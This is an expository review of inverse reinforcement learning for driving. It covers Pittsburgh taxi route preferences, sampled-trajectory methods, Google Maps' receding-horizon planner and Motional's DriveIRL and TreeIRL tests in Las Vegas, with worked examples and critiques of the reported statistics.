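Ziebart and colleagues also surveyed 21 college students who regularly drove in the city. For the most familiar of four trips, the students chose among seven routes in six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snow. No route was the favourite of more than eight students in any situation. Six students chose one route throughout, eleven chose two and four chose three. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that no more than two students preferred in any situation. Nine students disliked exploring unfamiliar areas, while eight liked it.

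Pooling drivers with different preferences can produce a preference that none of them has. Suppose one driver always takes route A, which is 2 minutes faster than route B but has two more turns, and another always takes B. If they drive equally often, their pooled record looks like that of one driver who is indifferent between the routes, and so finds a turn as bad as an extra minute. The first driver minds a turn less than that, and the second minds it more. The model treats the disagreement between them as randomness in one driver's choices.

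With enough trips from each driver, one can fit separate weights for each, and Ziebart and colleagues note that their method allows this. *Navigation Made Personal* (Delling, Goldberg and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to route planners, whose default settings suit an "average" driver. In one example, the default route differed significantly from the driver's GPS trace, while the route with adjusted weights matched it perfectly. Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) study how each taxi driver's preferences about where and when to work change as the driver learns. The Pittsburgh drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, so the pooled weights may combine different stages of learning as well as different tastes.

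### Mistakes or other preferences

Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 35% of 2,517 trips took the fastest route. In *Trip Router with Individualized Preferences (TRIP)*, Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz analysed two weeks of GPS data from each of 102 drivers in the Seattle area. They used this data to estimate the speed of each road for every quarter of an hour, with separate estimates for weekdays and weekends. By these estimates, 34.5% of trips followed the fastest route. The routes suggested by a conventional planner with fixed speeds matched 30% of trips.

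The other 65% of trips were not necessarily mistakes. A trip counted as taking the fastest route only if the two overlapped for 95% of their distance, so a driver who lost a few seconds on a side street could fail the test. Some drivers may have known about that day's traffic, which average speeds don't capture. Others may have preferred a scenic road or wanted to avoid a difficult merge.

Letchner and colleagues assumed that drivers knew the alternatives when they chose a route and preferred roads they had used before. If a driver typically takes 25 minutes when the fastest route takes 20, their route planner, TRIP, multiplies the time on familiar roads by 20/25, so a minute on a familiar road counts as 48 seconds. TRIP's routes matched 46.6% of the actual trips. But if the driver took 25 minutes only because they didn't know a faster road, the discount makes TRIP more likely to recommend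 the slow route again. Letchner and colleagues acknowledge that preference and ignorance are "indistinguishable in our data set".

Pittsburgh's taxi drivers seem less likely to have been ignorant, since all of them had lived in the area for at least 15 years. Still, a long-standing habit can be wrong, and a passenger may have chosen the route. In their paper on human behaviour modelling, Ziebart and colleagues list information the observer lacks and randomness in the person's decisions as possible sources of uncertainty.

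Testing on held-out trips doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose one driver avoids a bridge because he wrongly believes it is always congested, and another avoids it because she is afraid of heights. Both would avoid it on the held-out trips, so assigning the bridge a low reward improves the prediction score equally for both. But only the second would want a navigation system to avoid the bridge.

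This matters because the researchers wanted to recommend routes as well as predict them. An early abstract by Ziebart and colleagues proposes recommending routes that use cab drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. In a patent application, *System, Method and Device for Predicting Navigational Decision-Making Behavior*, Dey, Bagnell and Ziebart (2010) propose recommending drivers' own most probable routes to them, which for the first cabbie would mean repeating his mistake. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* evaluates predictions because the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess. Neither the Pittsburgh nor the Seattle study gave drivers accurate travel times to see who would change their route.

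## Records of vehicles in traffic: sampled trajectories in place of a grid

Route records show which road a driver takes. A self-driving car also needs to know how people drive on it: how fast they go, how hard they brake and how much room they leave. These choices involve continuous quantities, and a full grid over the positions and speeds of several cars is too large to sweep. If trajectories are continuous paths, the partition function becomes an integral, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes as

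$$Z(\theta) = \int \exp(\theta\cdot f_\tau)\,d\tau$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for real traffic. A common approximation replaces it with a sum over a limited list of trajectories that the driver could have followed.

### Estimating the partition function from a list

Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres a second comes up behind a lorry. A program called a sampler first generates trajectories the car could physically follow. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) do this by choosing a lane and a speed for the car to reach in five seconds. The car's position, speed and acceleration across the road, at the start and the end, give six conditions, which determine a fifth-degree polynomial for its sideways motion. Its final position along the road is free, so its forward motion has only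 five conditions, which determine a fourth-degree polynomial.

The next step is to simulate each candidate and compute its features. The usual exponential formula then gives each candidate a probability, with the partition function summed over the candidates alone. Here is a small example with three candidates and two features:

| Candidate | Speed lost (m/s) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Probability at zero weights | Probability after one update |
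|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 5 | 0 | 33.3% | 15.6% |
| Change lanes and slow down a little | 2 | 1 | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| Change lanes at full speed | 0 | 1 | 33.3% | 51.9% |

The driver changed lanes at full speed, so the demonstrated features are 0 for lost speed and 1 for sideways acceleration. At zero weights the expected features are 2.33 and 0.67, so the gradient is −2.33 for lost speed and +0.33 for sideways acceleration. Adding a tenth of the gradient to the weights gives the probabilities in the last column. The weight on sideways acceleration is positive only because the example uses a single scene. Scenes in which the driver stays behind a lorry would lower it.

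The candidates and their features don't depend on the weights, so the computer can generate and simulate the candidates once. Every later update only recalculates the probabilities, without solving a planning problem in an inner loop.

However, a plain sum gives more influence to trajectories that the sampler generates often. Suppose a sampler generates routes A and B once each and route C ten times, with trivial differences in speed. The driver still takes C on only 10% of trips, so the fitted penalties have to be larger, and the penalty for a turn rises from the equivalent of 39 seconds of driving to 51. Guided cost learning corrects for this by dividing each term by the probability of generating that sample.

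*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. If A, B and C fall into separate bins, the estimate returns to 39 seconds. But the bins are themselves a discretisation, and the estimate depends on their width. If A and B share a bin and C has its own, C counts as much as A and B together, and the estimate is about 45 seconds.

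### Approximating around a single trajectory

A different approach, from *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) by Levine and Koltun, needs no list of candidates. It approximates the reward near the demonstration by a quadratic function. For a small change $\delta$ to the demonstrated trajectory $\tau$,

$$R(\tau+\delta) \approx R(\tau) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

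where $g$ holds the first derivatives of the reward and $H$ the second derivatives. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the exponential of this expression is a bell curve, and its integral has a standard formula. Five seconds of steering and acceleration, in steps of 0.1 seconds, make 100 numbers, so $H$ has 10,000 entries. This avoids the exponential growth of a grid.

An example with a single quantity shows how the weight is estimated. Suppose the reward for driving at speed $v$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta(v-30)^2$ and the driver goes at 28 metres a second. The model's distribution over speeds is normal, with mean 30 and variance $1/\theta$. The demonstration is most likely when the standard deviation is 2, so the estimate is $\theta = 0.25$. If the driver had gone at 26, the estimate would be a quarter of that.

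This approximation compares the demonstration only with small variations on it. If a driver at a roundabout waits for another car to pass, the method compares this with braking slightly earlier or later, but not with entering first, so it misses most of what the decision to wait reveals. The integral is also infinite if the reward curves upwards in any direction at the demonstration. The approximation requires driving to be locally optimal, and Huang and colleagues doubt that real driving always is.

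Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) replaced the full set of trajectories with the single best one under the current weights. For the driver who splits trips 50/40/10 among A, B and C, the approximate log-likelihood is the average reward of the driver's trips minus the reward of the best route. Taken literally, this makes zero weights the best fit, and the widest-margin rule has the same problem with imperfect choices. The approximation also requires a new optimisation after every update.

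### Where a grid remains affordable

A grid is still practical when the state is only a position on the ground. A square of 50 by 50 metres with 25-centimetre cells has 40,000 states, far fewer than the road graph of Pittsburgh. In *Watch This* (2016), Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner used a grid of positions to plan paths in cities, a year after Wulfmeier and colleagues had introduced neural rewards on a grid.

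The result is a cost map, which gives each cell its own cost. According to Huang and colleagues, Wulfmeier and others used such maps for large-scale vehicle navigation in 2017, but the neural network can make the reward harder to interpret and less general. A cost map can show that drivers keep away from the kerb, but not how they trade speed against the distance to a moving car if the state contains only positions.

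More recently, *GoIRL* (2025) used a two-dimensional grid to predict where vehicles will go. The method converts recorded trajectories into sequences of cells, solves a soft Bellman equation and samples several plans from the resulting policy. It then fits smooth Bézier curves to the plans, which restores the detail the grid removed. The destination is unknown in this task, so neural networks have to infer it too.

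Including other cars in a grid requires much coarser cells. Jain, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, modelled a freeway driver with another vehicle merging in front. Their state consists of two distances and two relative speeds, each divided into five intervals, and whether the merging vehicle is a truck, which gives $5^4 \times 2$, or 1,250, states.

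Koev's master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (2026), uses a method that learns the soft value $Q$ of each action directly and calculates the reward afterwards, much as Li and Burdick's method does. The method needs neither a grid nor a list of candidate trajectories, but Koev tested it on simulated drivers, not on traffic records. Recent driving research does not seem to have settled on a standard method.

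### The roundabout experiment

Wu and colleagues tested their sampler on trajectories from the INTERACTION dataset, recorded at two roundabouts in the United States. At one, they selected 113 cars driving freely across and used 80 to fit the weights and 33 for testing. At the other, they selected 233 pairs of cars, each with one car trying to enter and one already in the roundabout, and used 150 pairs for fitting and 83 for testing.

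The sampler first searches for paths that avoid collisions, then uses a simulated steering controller to make them smooth enough for a car to follow. For each path, it calculates the fastest speed profile within the car's physical limits and generates variations on it. If another car is approaching, it does this separately for going first and for giving way.

The features for free driving were the squared difference from the speed limit, forward and sideways acceleration, and jerk, which is how abruptly the forward acceleration changes. For interactions, Wu and colleagues added two measures of how close the cars would come within the next second. They compared their method with the two approximations around single trajectories and with guided cost learning. The errors are average distances between the predicted and actual trajectories:

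| Method | Training time, free driving | Training time, interactions | Error, free driving | Error, interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.21 m | 0.066 m |
| Quadratic approximation | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 0.23 m | 0.14 m |
| Single best trajectory | 30 hours | 21 hours | 0.29 m | 0.14 m |
| Guided cost learning | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.73 m | 1.53 m |

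Sampling took about a minute because the program generated all the candidates only once. It was just 2 centimetres more accurate than the quadratic approximation in free driving, but its error was half as large in interactions, as one would expect if comparing "go first" with "give way" helps. The comparison with guided cost learning is less informative, because that method had to train neural networks on 80 or 150 demonstrations without hand-chosen features.

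The weights also worked at merging sites that Wu and colleagues had not used for fitting. The error in interactions rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres. In free driving it rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres, still lower than the other methods' errors.

Wu and colleagues' method also gave the recorded trajectories the highest likelihood, but they calculated every method's likelihood against candidates from their own sampler. This probably favours their weights, which they had fitted to such candidates. Resampling by bins raised the log-likelihood for interactions from −557 to −516, while the position error rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

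The weights are harder to interpret. Relative to a weight of 1 for forward acceleration, jerk had a weight of 0.363 in free driving and 0.007 in interactions. Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact. The low weight may also come from the method's penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to concentrate weight on one of two related features, and jerk is closely related to acceleration.

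The two measures of closeness had weights of only 0.007 and 0.022. The sampler had already removed paths that would lead to a collision, so the fit never compared the drivers' choices with crashing. The small weights therefore don't mean that drivers hardly care about hitting other cars.

### About thirty options on a highway

Huang, Wu and Lv studied ordinary commuters on US Highway 101, using 15 minutes of a public record called NGSIM. Cameras had followed nearly 3,000 vehicles along 640 metres of road. Huang and colleagues selected 100 of them, half of which changed lanes, and fitted a separate reward to each vehicle.

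For each scene, the sampler combined up to three lanes with 11 target speeds, from 5 metres a second below the current speed to 5 above it, which gave about 30 candidate trajectories. In the simulation, the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths until the gap in front became too small, then slowed according to a standard car-following model. The features covered speed, comfort, the time gaps in front and behind, and how much the driver forced others to brake. Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at −10 because a fixed weight predicted behaviour better than a learned one.

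They also fitted a pooled reward to 150 trajectories from 20 vehicles. To score each model, they took its three most probable candidates and measured how far the closest one ended from the car's actual position after five seconds:

| Model | Average error on test scenes |
|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 2.07 m |
| Pooled reward | 2.68 m |
| Standard rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
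| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The last two models produce only one prediction each, while the rewards are allowed three, so the table exaggerates the advantage of learning a reward. The advantage of individual rewards over the pooled one is also less certain than it looks. Huang and colleagues cut each vehicle's record of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 trajectories of five seconds, then chose 35 at random for fitting and 15 for testing. The 50 trajectories add up to 250 seconds, so they must overlap. In a 60-second record with evenly spaced starts, neighbouring trajectories share almost four seconds. An individual reward was therefore usually tested on moments also used to fit it.

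Drivers differ, and some of the fitted rewards plausibly explain what people did. One driver's reward put more weight on speed than on comfort, and a high weight on not making others brake. The model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which the driver did. Another driver's reward emphasised comfort, and the model gave an 88% probability to staying in the slower lane.

In practice, a car has to forecast how other vehicles will move. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded movements with forecasts, the error of the individual rewards rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres, while that of the pooled reward rose only from 2.68 to 2.72 metres.

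Wu and colleagues describe their result as essentially an average over the drivers, so, like the pooled weights from Pittsburgh, it may not fit any one of them. Koev warns that a reward fitted to a mixture of calm and aggressive drivers can end up close to one group, more or less arbitrarily. Pooling can also reduce safety, because if a minority of the demonstrations are dangerous, the reward can absorb some of that behaviour and lead to more collisions than a safe driver would have.

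### When the sampler leaves out route C

All of these rewards depend on the options that the sampler offers. Suppose it generates only routes A and B for the driver who splits trips 50/40/10, and we discard the trips by C. The odds between A and B are all that remains:

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.4} = 0.223 = 2\,c_m - 2\,c_t$$

This is one equation for two weights. The original penalties of 0.322 per minute and 0.210 per turn satisfy it, making a turn as bad as 39 seconds. Penalties of 0.112 and 0, which make turns irrelevant, also satisfy it, as do 1.112 and 1, which make a turn as bad as 54 seconds. All three pairs predict the same split between A and B, so more trips on these two routes cannot distinguish them.

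A fitting program will still return an answer. Huang and colleagues subtract a small penalty proportional to the squared weights. With that penalty, the program would choose a reward of about −0.056 per minute and +0.056 per turn here, so the driver would appear to like turning.

The weight estimates get worse if the driver's average includes the trips by C but the partition function still omits C. The minutes and turns add up to 22 on both A and B, but to 22.5 on the driver's average trip. Raising both weights by the same amount therefore always improves the fit, and the driver appears to prefer long journeys with many turns. In both papers, the published training formula sums only over generated trajectories, so a demonstration unlike any of them could distort the weights in this way. The penalties on large weights limit the distortion.

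A third option is to replace each demonstration with the most similar candidate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, choosing the candidate that ends closest to the recorded position. If we match the commuter's routes by duration, trips by route C count as trips by route B. A and B then have equal shares, which implies that the driver either considers a turn exactly as bad as a minute or cares about neither.

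The study used city driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 10 to 30 candidate trajectories per scene and a neural network that predicted how other road users would respond to each one. In 69.9% of 2,246 test scenes, the candidate closest to the recorded trajectory was among the model's three most probable. Some error remained even when the model had the other road users' actual future movements. The study attributes this partly to the coarse list of candidates and partly to the linear cost function. A maximum-margin method fitted to the same data did almost as well, so the maximum-entropy principle contributed little to the accuracy.

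The demonstrations in that study came from the vehicle labelled as the self-driving car in each scene. Huang and colleagues chose these vehicles because their driving was never aggressive or unsafe. They describe the result as human-like, but Waymo's software may have produced some of the recorded driving.

A sampled candidate can also get too little weight if the simulation gets its consequences wrong. In the highway study, Huang and colleagues tried keeping the surrounding cars on their recorded paths whatever the driver did. Moving into a small gap then often ended in a simulated crash, although a real driver behind would have braked. With the paths fixed, the error of the individual rewards fell slightly on the fitting data, from 1.57 to 1.53 metres, but rose on the test data from 2.07 to 2.15 metres. The test error of the pooled reward rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. Huang and colleagues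 add that their reward is tailored to scoring this kind of candidate, and that using it in ordinary reinforcement learning needs further investigation.

Jain and colleagues' experiments show how comparing demonstrations with other trajectories can reveal what someone avoids. In a small, noise-free grid world, their demonstrator never entered the blue squares. Their two methods used no information about other trajectories or about where each action led, and gave blue a weight close to zero. A rival method, relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, compared the demonstrations with random trajectories that did cross blue squares, and correctly gave blue a negative weight.

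On the freeway, they fitted rewards to 12 trajectories, picked from 260 because the drivers accelerated often, which they considered a sign of risky driving. The relative-entropy method compared these with a random selection from all 260. It gave a weight of 15.89 to getting ahead of a merging truck, while the other three methods gave this feature weights between −0.12 and 0.45. The method with the best likelihood ranked safety and travel time inconsistently across runs. It put travel time first in 40% of its runs, with a log-likelihood of about −1,890, compared with an average of −1,891 over all runs.

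## Systems in use: Google Maps routing and a self-driving car in Las Vegas

Most of the studies so far judged an inferred reward by how well it predicted recorded behaviour. Google has also used such a reward to choose routes in Google Maps, and Motional, a self-driving company backed by Hyundai, has used one to decide how a test car drove along the Las Vegas Strip. Google planned on a road graph more than 600 times the size of Pittsburgh's, while Motional avoided planning over states by scoring a short list of trajectories.

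### One reward model for the world's roads

The road graph in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* has 200 million states. Barnes and colleagues fitted rewards to 110 million trips by Google Maps users and kept another 10 million for evaluation. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and used about 100 road segments. The features include predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and type of road. The largest model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments for individual edges of the graph. Google trained it on a large cluster, using the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

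A reward suits this task better than a policy because the best turn at a junction depends on the destination. A table of turns for every possible destination would need 200 million times as many entries as a table of rewards. Google calculates the rewards for the whole graph once and stores them (Barnes, 2023, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*). When someone asks for directions, an ordinary route search finds the path with the highest total reward. Google uses the probabilities over routes only during training.

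### Where the savings came from

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because fitting the reward to a trip requires all the reasonable routes between its start and its destination. They didn't measure how much this division sped up training, because the features of the whole graph seemed too large for the processors' fast memory. Each region's reward predicted trips less well in other regions than in its own. They attribute this to local preferences, though local map errors could have the same effect.

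They also compressed the graph. The computer stores one row per road segment, with a slot for each exit. Every row is as long as the one for the segment with the most exits, so most slots are empty. Splitting the few segments with many exits into several nodes makes all the rows shorter. When a segment has only one exit, merging it with the next segment removes a row. In the test region, the two steps cut the graph from 124,402 nodes to 84,944 and the slots per row from 4.9 to 3.0. Training ran 2.7 times as fast, and the share of exactly matched routes hardly changed (45.4% before and 45.5% after). Merging alone made training 2.3 times as fast.

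Merging segments adds up their features. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the total reward of a route does not change. A neural network can give the combined segment a different reward from the sum of its parts' rewards, so for neural rewards the compression is an approximation.

Barnes and colleagues also reduce computation by choosing better starting values. They start each junction at the weight of its best route, which a shortest-path search finds quickly, rather than starting every junction except the destination at zero. In the four-node graph used earlier, $Z(A)$ took three sweeps to reach its final value of 0.353. With the new starting values, it begins at 0.135, rises to 0.217 after one sweep and reaches 0.353 after two. On the real road graph, the change made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

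The largest algorithmic change was to limit how far ahead the model spreads probability across routes. Receding horizon inverse planning, or RHIP (a different method from Xu and colleagues' similarly named one), uses the soft Bellman equation for the next $H$ turns and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. In the four-node graph, a horizon of one turn compares the best route through B, with a reward of −2, with the best route through C, with −2.5, so the model predicts that 62% of drivers go to B. A horizon of two turns also includes the second route through B, which raises the share to 77%, the same as in the full maximum-entropy model.

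Several older methods are special cases. A horizon of zero gives maximum margin planning, a horizon of one gives Ramachandran and Amir's junction-by-junction model, and an unlimited horizon gives the maximum-entropy model. Any finite horizon removes the risk of an infinite partition function. With a horizon of ten turns, the method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than standard maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the routes over the next stretch and make only a rough plan beyond it.

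Two other attempts failed. The first used Arnoldi iteration, a well-known method for finding the dominant eigenvector of a matrix, which is what the backward pass amounts to. The entries of this eigenvector shrink exponentially with distance from the destination. At a reward of −1.5 per street, a junction 100 streets away has a weight of about $10^{-65}$. An error of $10^{-12}$ is harmless near the destination but far larger than that weight, and the probability of a turn depends on the ratio between such weights. Some computed weights even came out negative. The second attempt stored only the edges that exist, without empty slots, which saved memory but made training 50 times slower in Bekasi, Indonesia. The direct solver for the forward pass helped only on small graphs.

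### How much better the routes were

Worldwide, the share of car trips that exactly matched the suggested route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The baseline was predicted travel time plus penalties that Google had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Under this measure, a trip that differs by a single street counts as a failure. Average overlap with the driver's route, which gives partial credit, rose less, from 0.691 to 0.721.

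The detailed comparisons come from nine test areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, because training on the whole world was too expensive to repeat for every method:

| Method and reward | Car trips matched | Two-wheeler trips matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
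| RHIP, adjustment for each edge | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Junction-by-junction, neural network plus adjustments | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy, neural network plus adjustments | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP, neural network plus adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The 24% gain for mopeds and scooters comes from the last column. The study had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, although Barnes calls the result a gain in the "global" match rate and Rawat and Rust repeat the description. The baseline was also weak for these vehicles, since the hand-tuned penalties matched slightly fewer trips than the fastest route did.

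RHIP's advantage over the next-best inverse method is very small: 0.4% for cars, or about two more trips in 1,000. Barnes and colleagues call the differences statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They argue that their test is conservative because all the methods were tested on the same trips, but it also doesn't correct for their having tried several horizons and kept the best. RHIP's overlap with drivers' routes was not significantly better. The training speed is a good reason to use a ten-turn horizon, but these accuracy figures are weak evidence for a theory of how people plan.

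The per-edge adjustments contributed far more than the choice of algorithm. For cars, the best model gained 7.6 percentage points over the baseline. RHIP gained 6.5 points with the adjustments alone and 2.8 with a weighted sum of features. We can't learn anything about a street in Manila from an adjustment for one in Cairo. An adjustment can also absorb whatever made drivers use or avoid a street, as with the per-segment feature in the Pittsburgh study.

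A model can suggest good routes without estimating their probabilities well. Under the maximum-entropy method, the model with adjustments alone matched 49.2% of car trips, and the neural network alone matched 45.4%. But their average log probabilities for the recorded routes were −26.7 and −3.7, or about 1 in 400 billion and 1 in 42. The model that suggested better routes was therefore much worse at describing how drivers vary. Google could accept this because Maps needs only the best route.

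### Suboptimal trips and a gate in Nottingham

Before fitting, Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, relying on experts with at least five years' experience curating routing databases. They acknowledge that the reward will still include some things that do not reflect what users want.

More filtering wouldn't necessarily help, because deciding that a trip is suboptimal already requires a view of what the driver wanted. An unusually long trip may be a mistake or a scenic drive. Removing poor choices also removes evidence about trade-offs, as it did when we discarded the commuter's trips by route C.

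A reward can be useful without being a preference, as one of the study's examples shows. In Nottingham, Google's map listed a road as private property because it had a gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. The model learned a large positive adjustment for the gated segment. Total rewards in the model can't exceed zero, so the adjustment cancels a false penalty without making the road attractive in itself.

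The Nottingham adjustment corrected an error in the map. Drivers there presumably wanted a short, easy route, like everyone else. If someone locks the gate for good, their preferences will stay the same, but Google Maps will keep sending them that way until Google fits the stored reward to new trips. In Spokane the map had the opposite error. It showed a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the model gave that segment a large negative adjustment. Barnes and colleagues found this case, and one in Syracuse where a road is occasionally closed, by looking for the largest adjustments in each region. Very large adjustments may therefore be more useful for finding map errors than for learning about drivers' preferences.

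### Users' choices or the app's advice

Google recorded the trips while the app was giving directions. A driver who follows the directions without thinking reveals the app's reward rather than their own. The study's discussion of limitations omits this problem.

Following advice can change the inferred preferences a great deal. Suppose the commuters with routes A, B and C would split their trips 50/40/10 if left alone, which makes a turn as bad as 39 seconds. Now an app recommends A, and on 70% of trips the driver simply obeys. The shares become 85%, 12% and 3%. Fitting the same two weights gives

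$$c_m = \tfrac{1}{5}\log\frac{0.85}{0.03} = 0.669, \qquad c_t = c_m - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.85}{0.12} = -0.310$$

The cost of a turn is now negative, so drivers appear to value each turn as much as saving about 28 seconds. Their preferences haven't changed, but the recommended route has two more turns than B, and the model treats following the recommendation as a preference for the route's features.

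Drivers who followed the app's directions could have biased Google's results in either direction. The trips took place under the existing system, so these drivers probably raised the baseline's score. But the study used fixed travel-time predictions, and the live app may have used current traffic. If so, a new reward could improve its match rate partly by learning to imitate the app. The baseline matched only 43% of trips, but we can't tell how many of the mismatches were the driver's decision.

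Varying the advice at random would help. Suppose the app recommends A to half of the commuters and B to the other half. In the second group, the shares are 15% for A, 82% for B and 3% for C. Each route's share among drivers to whom the app did not recommend it is then 15% for A, 12% for B and 3% for C, which matches the proportions of the original 50/40/10 split. This works as long as the drivers who make up their own minds ignore the recommendation completely.

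Google ran live experiments comparing versions of Maps. Barnes writes that the model "provides intuitive wins" in them, but gives no figures and doesn't say what the experiments measured. If they measured how often people followed the suggested route, drivers who follow whatever Maps suggests would raise every version's score. Arrival times, or how often people left the route, would be better evidence of whether drivers benefited.

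### DriveIRL: propose, check and score

Barnes and colleagues considered a design for Maps that needed much less computation, in which the reward would only rank the five or so routes that Google's existing software returns. They rejected it because the route the driver took is often missing from that list. Motional's engineers accepted a similar restriction for driving in traffic, where a full grid over several cars would take too much computation. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe their system, DriveIRL, in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the first learned planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using inverse reinforcement learning.

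The car receives a route in advance. A hand-written generator then combines constant accelerations, from braking at 5 metres per second squared to speeding up at 1.5, with a few turning radii for returning to the centre of the lane. It usually produces 50 to 150 trajectories. They all follow the route, and the engineers removed lane changes from the training data, so the reward mainly concerns speed and following distance.

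A safety filter can then remove dangerous proposals. It calculates what would happen if our car followed the proposal for one second and then braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, while the car ahead braked harder, at 3.5. The proposal fails if the gap would fall below 1.5 metres. If both cars are travelling at 10 metres a second and the proposal is to keep that speed, our car covers 10 metres in the first second and 20 more while braking, and the car ahead stops after 14.3 metres. The proposal therefore needs a gap of about 17 metres, or slightly more because the filter also limits how abruptly the braking can begin. With a gap of 15 metres it fails, but a proposal that starts by slowing at 2 metres per second squared passes because it needs only about 9 metres.

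A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining proposals. Its inputs include the time to a possible collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, the speed limit, jerk, sideways acceleration and how smoothly the proposal continues the car's recent movement. The exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities over the list, and training raises the probability of the safe proposal closest to the human driver's trajectory. When the engineers used the exact human trajectory as the target instead, the comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.553. Allowing unsafe proposals as targets raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.036.

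The training objective also departs from maximum likelihood. To stop easy, common situations from dominating, Phan-Minh and colleagues multiply each example's loss by $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is the probability of the target, so the weight is 0.01 when $P = 0.9$ and 0.81 when $P = 0.1$. This weighting improved the driving scores, but the model no longer reproduces the demonstrated averages. For the commuter's 50/40/10 record, the best fit under this objective is about 45/40/15, and a turn becomes as bad as 46 seconds instead of 39.

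### DriveIRL in simulation and on the road

The data came from skilled drivers in central Las Vegas and consisted of 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds, or 556 hours. Three-fifths of the scenes were for training. On 3,000 test scenes, Phan-Minh and colleagues compared DriveIRL with a standard hand-written rule for following the car ahead and with driving at constant speed:

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort (higher is better) | Deviation from the human driver |
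|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 2.35 |
| Car-following rule | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.992 | 3.96 |

Learning most clearly helped the planner drive more like the human driver. The hand-written rule was almost as safe as DriveIRL without its filter, and more comfortable. The simulation replayed the recorded movements of the other cars, so they could not react to the planner. It also moved the car directly along its planned path, which exaggerated jerk, so the comfort scores are probably too low.

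On the Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator intervened twice for undesired behaviour and otherwise only where the rules required it, for example at roadworks. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator intervened only where required. These distances are too short to show that the filter helped. At the first run's rate of two interventions for undesired behaviour in 8.8 miles, the car would have about a one in five chance of driving 6.9 miles without one.

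A larger test came three years later. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, drove both versions of DriveIRL again in Las Vegas, along with a successor, and counted takeovers for safety and reports of poor driving:

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of slow driving | Miles per report of discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL without filter | 64.3 | 1.43 | 5.85 | 1.74 |
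| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | None reported | 1.40 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 134.2 | 2.42 |

Tomov and colleagues call the DriveIRL results consistent with those of 2022, which seems generous for the version without the filter. At that version's rate of one takeover every 1.43 miles, the original 8.8-mile drive would have had about six takeovers instead of two. The filter clearly helped this time, but it made the car slower and less comfortable. In any given scene, most of DriveIRL's fixed proposals brake or accelerate too much, so once the filter has removed the unsafe ones, the scorer may have no good option left.

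TreeIRL keeps the learned scorer and replaces the fixed list with a search. The car can choose among five levels of jerk every half-second for eight seconds, giving $5^{16}$ (about 150 billion) possible sequences. Monte Carlo tree search, also used in the Go program AlphaGo, simulates sequences and explores the promising ones more. After 400 rounds, which take about 10 milliseconds, it passes 100 trajectories to the scorer. Tomov and colleagues trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of human driving.

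TreeIRL's tree search uses a hand-written reward, with weights that the engineers chose for collisions, speed, clearance and comfort. The learned reward only picks the most human-like of the promising trajectories that the search finds. It still seems to matter, because TreeIRL caused discomfort less often than tree search alone and more than doubled the distance between takeovers. But the system avoids crashes mainly because of the hand-written reward, so we can't infer from the scorer's weights how human drivers value safety.

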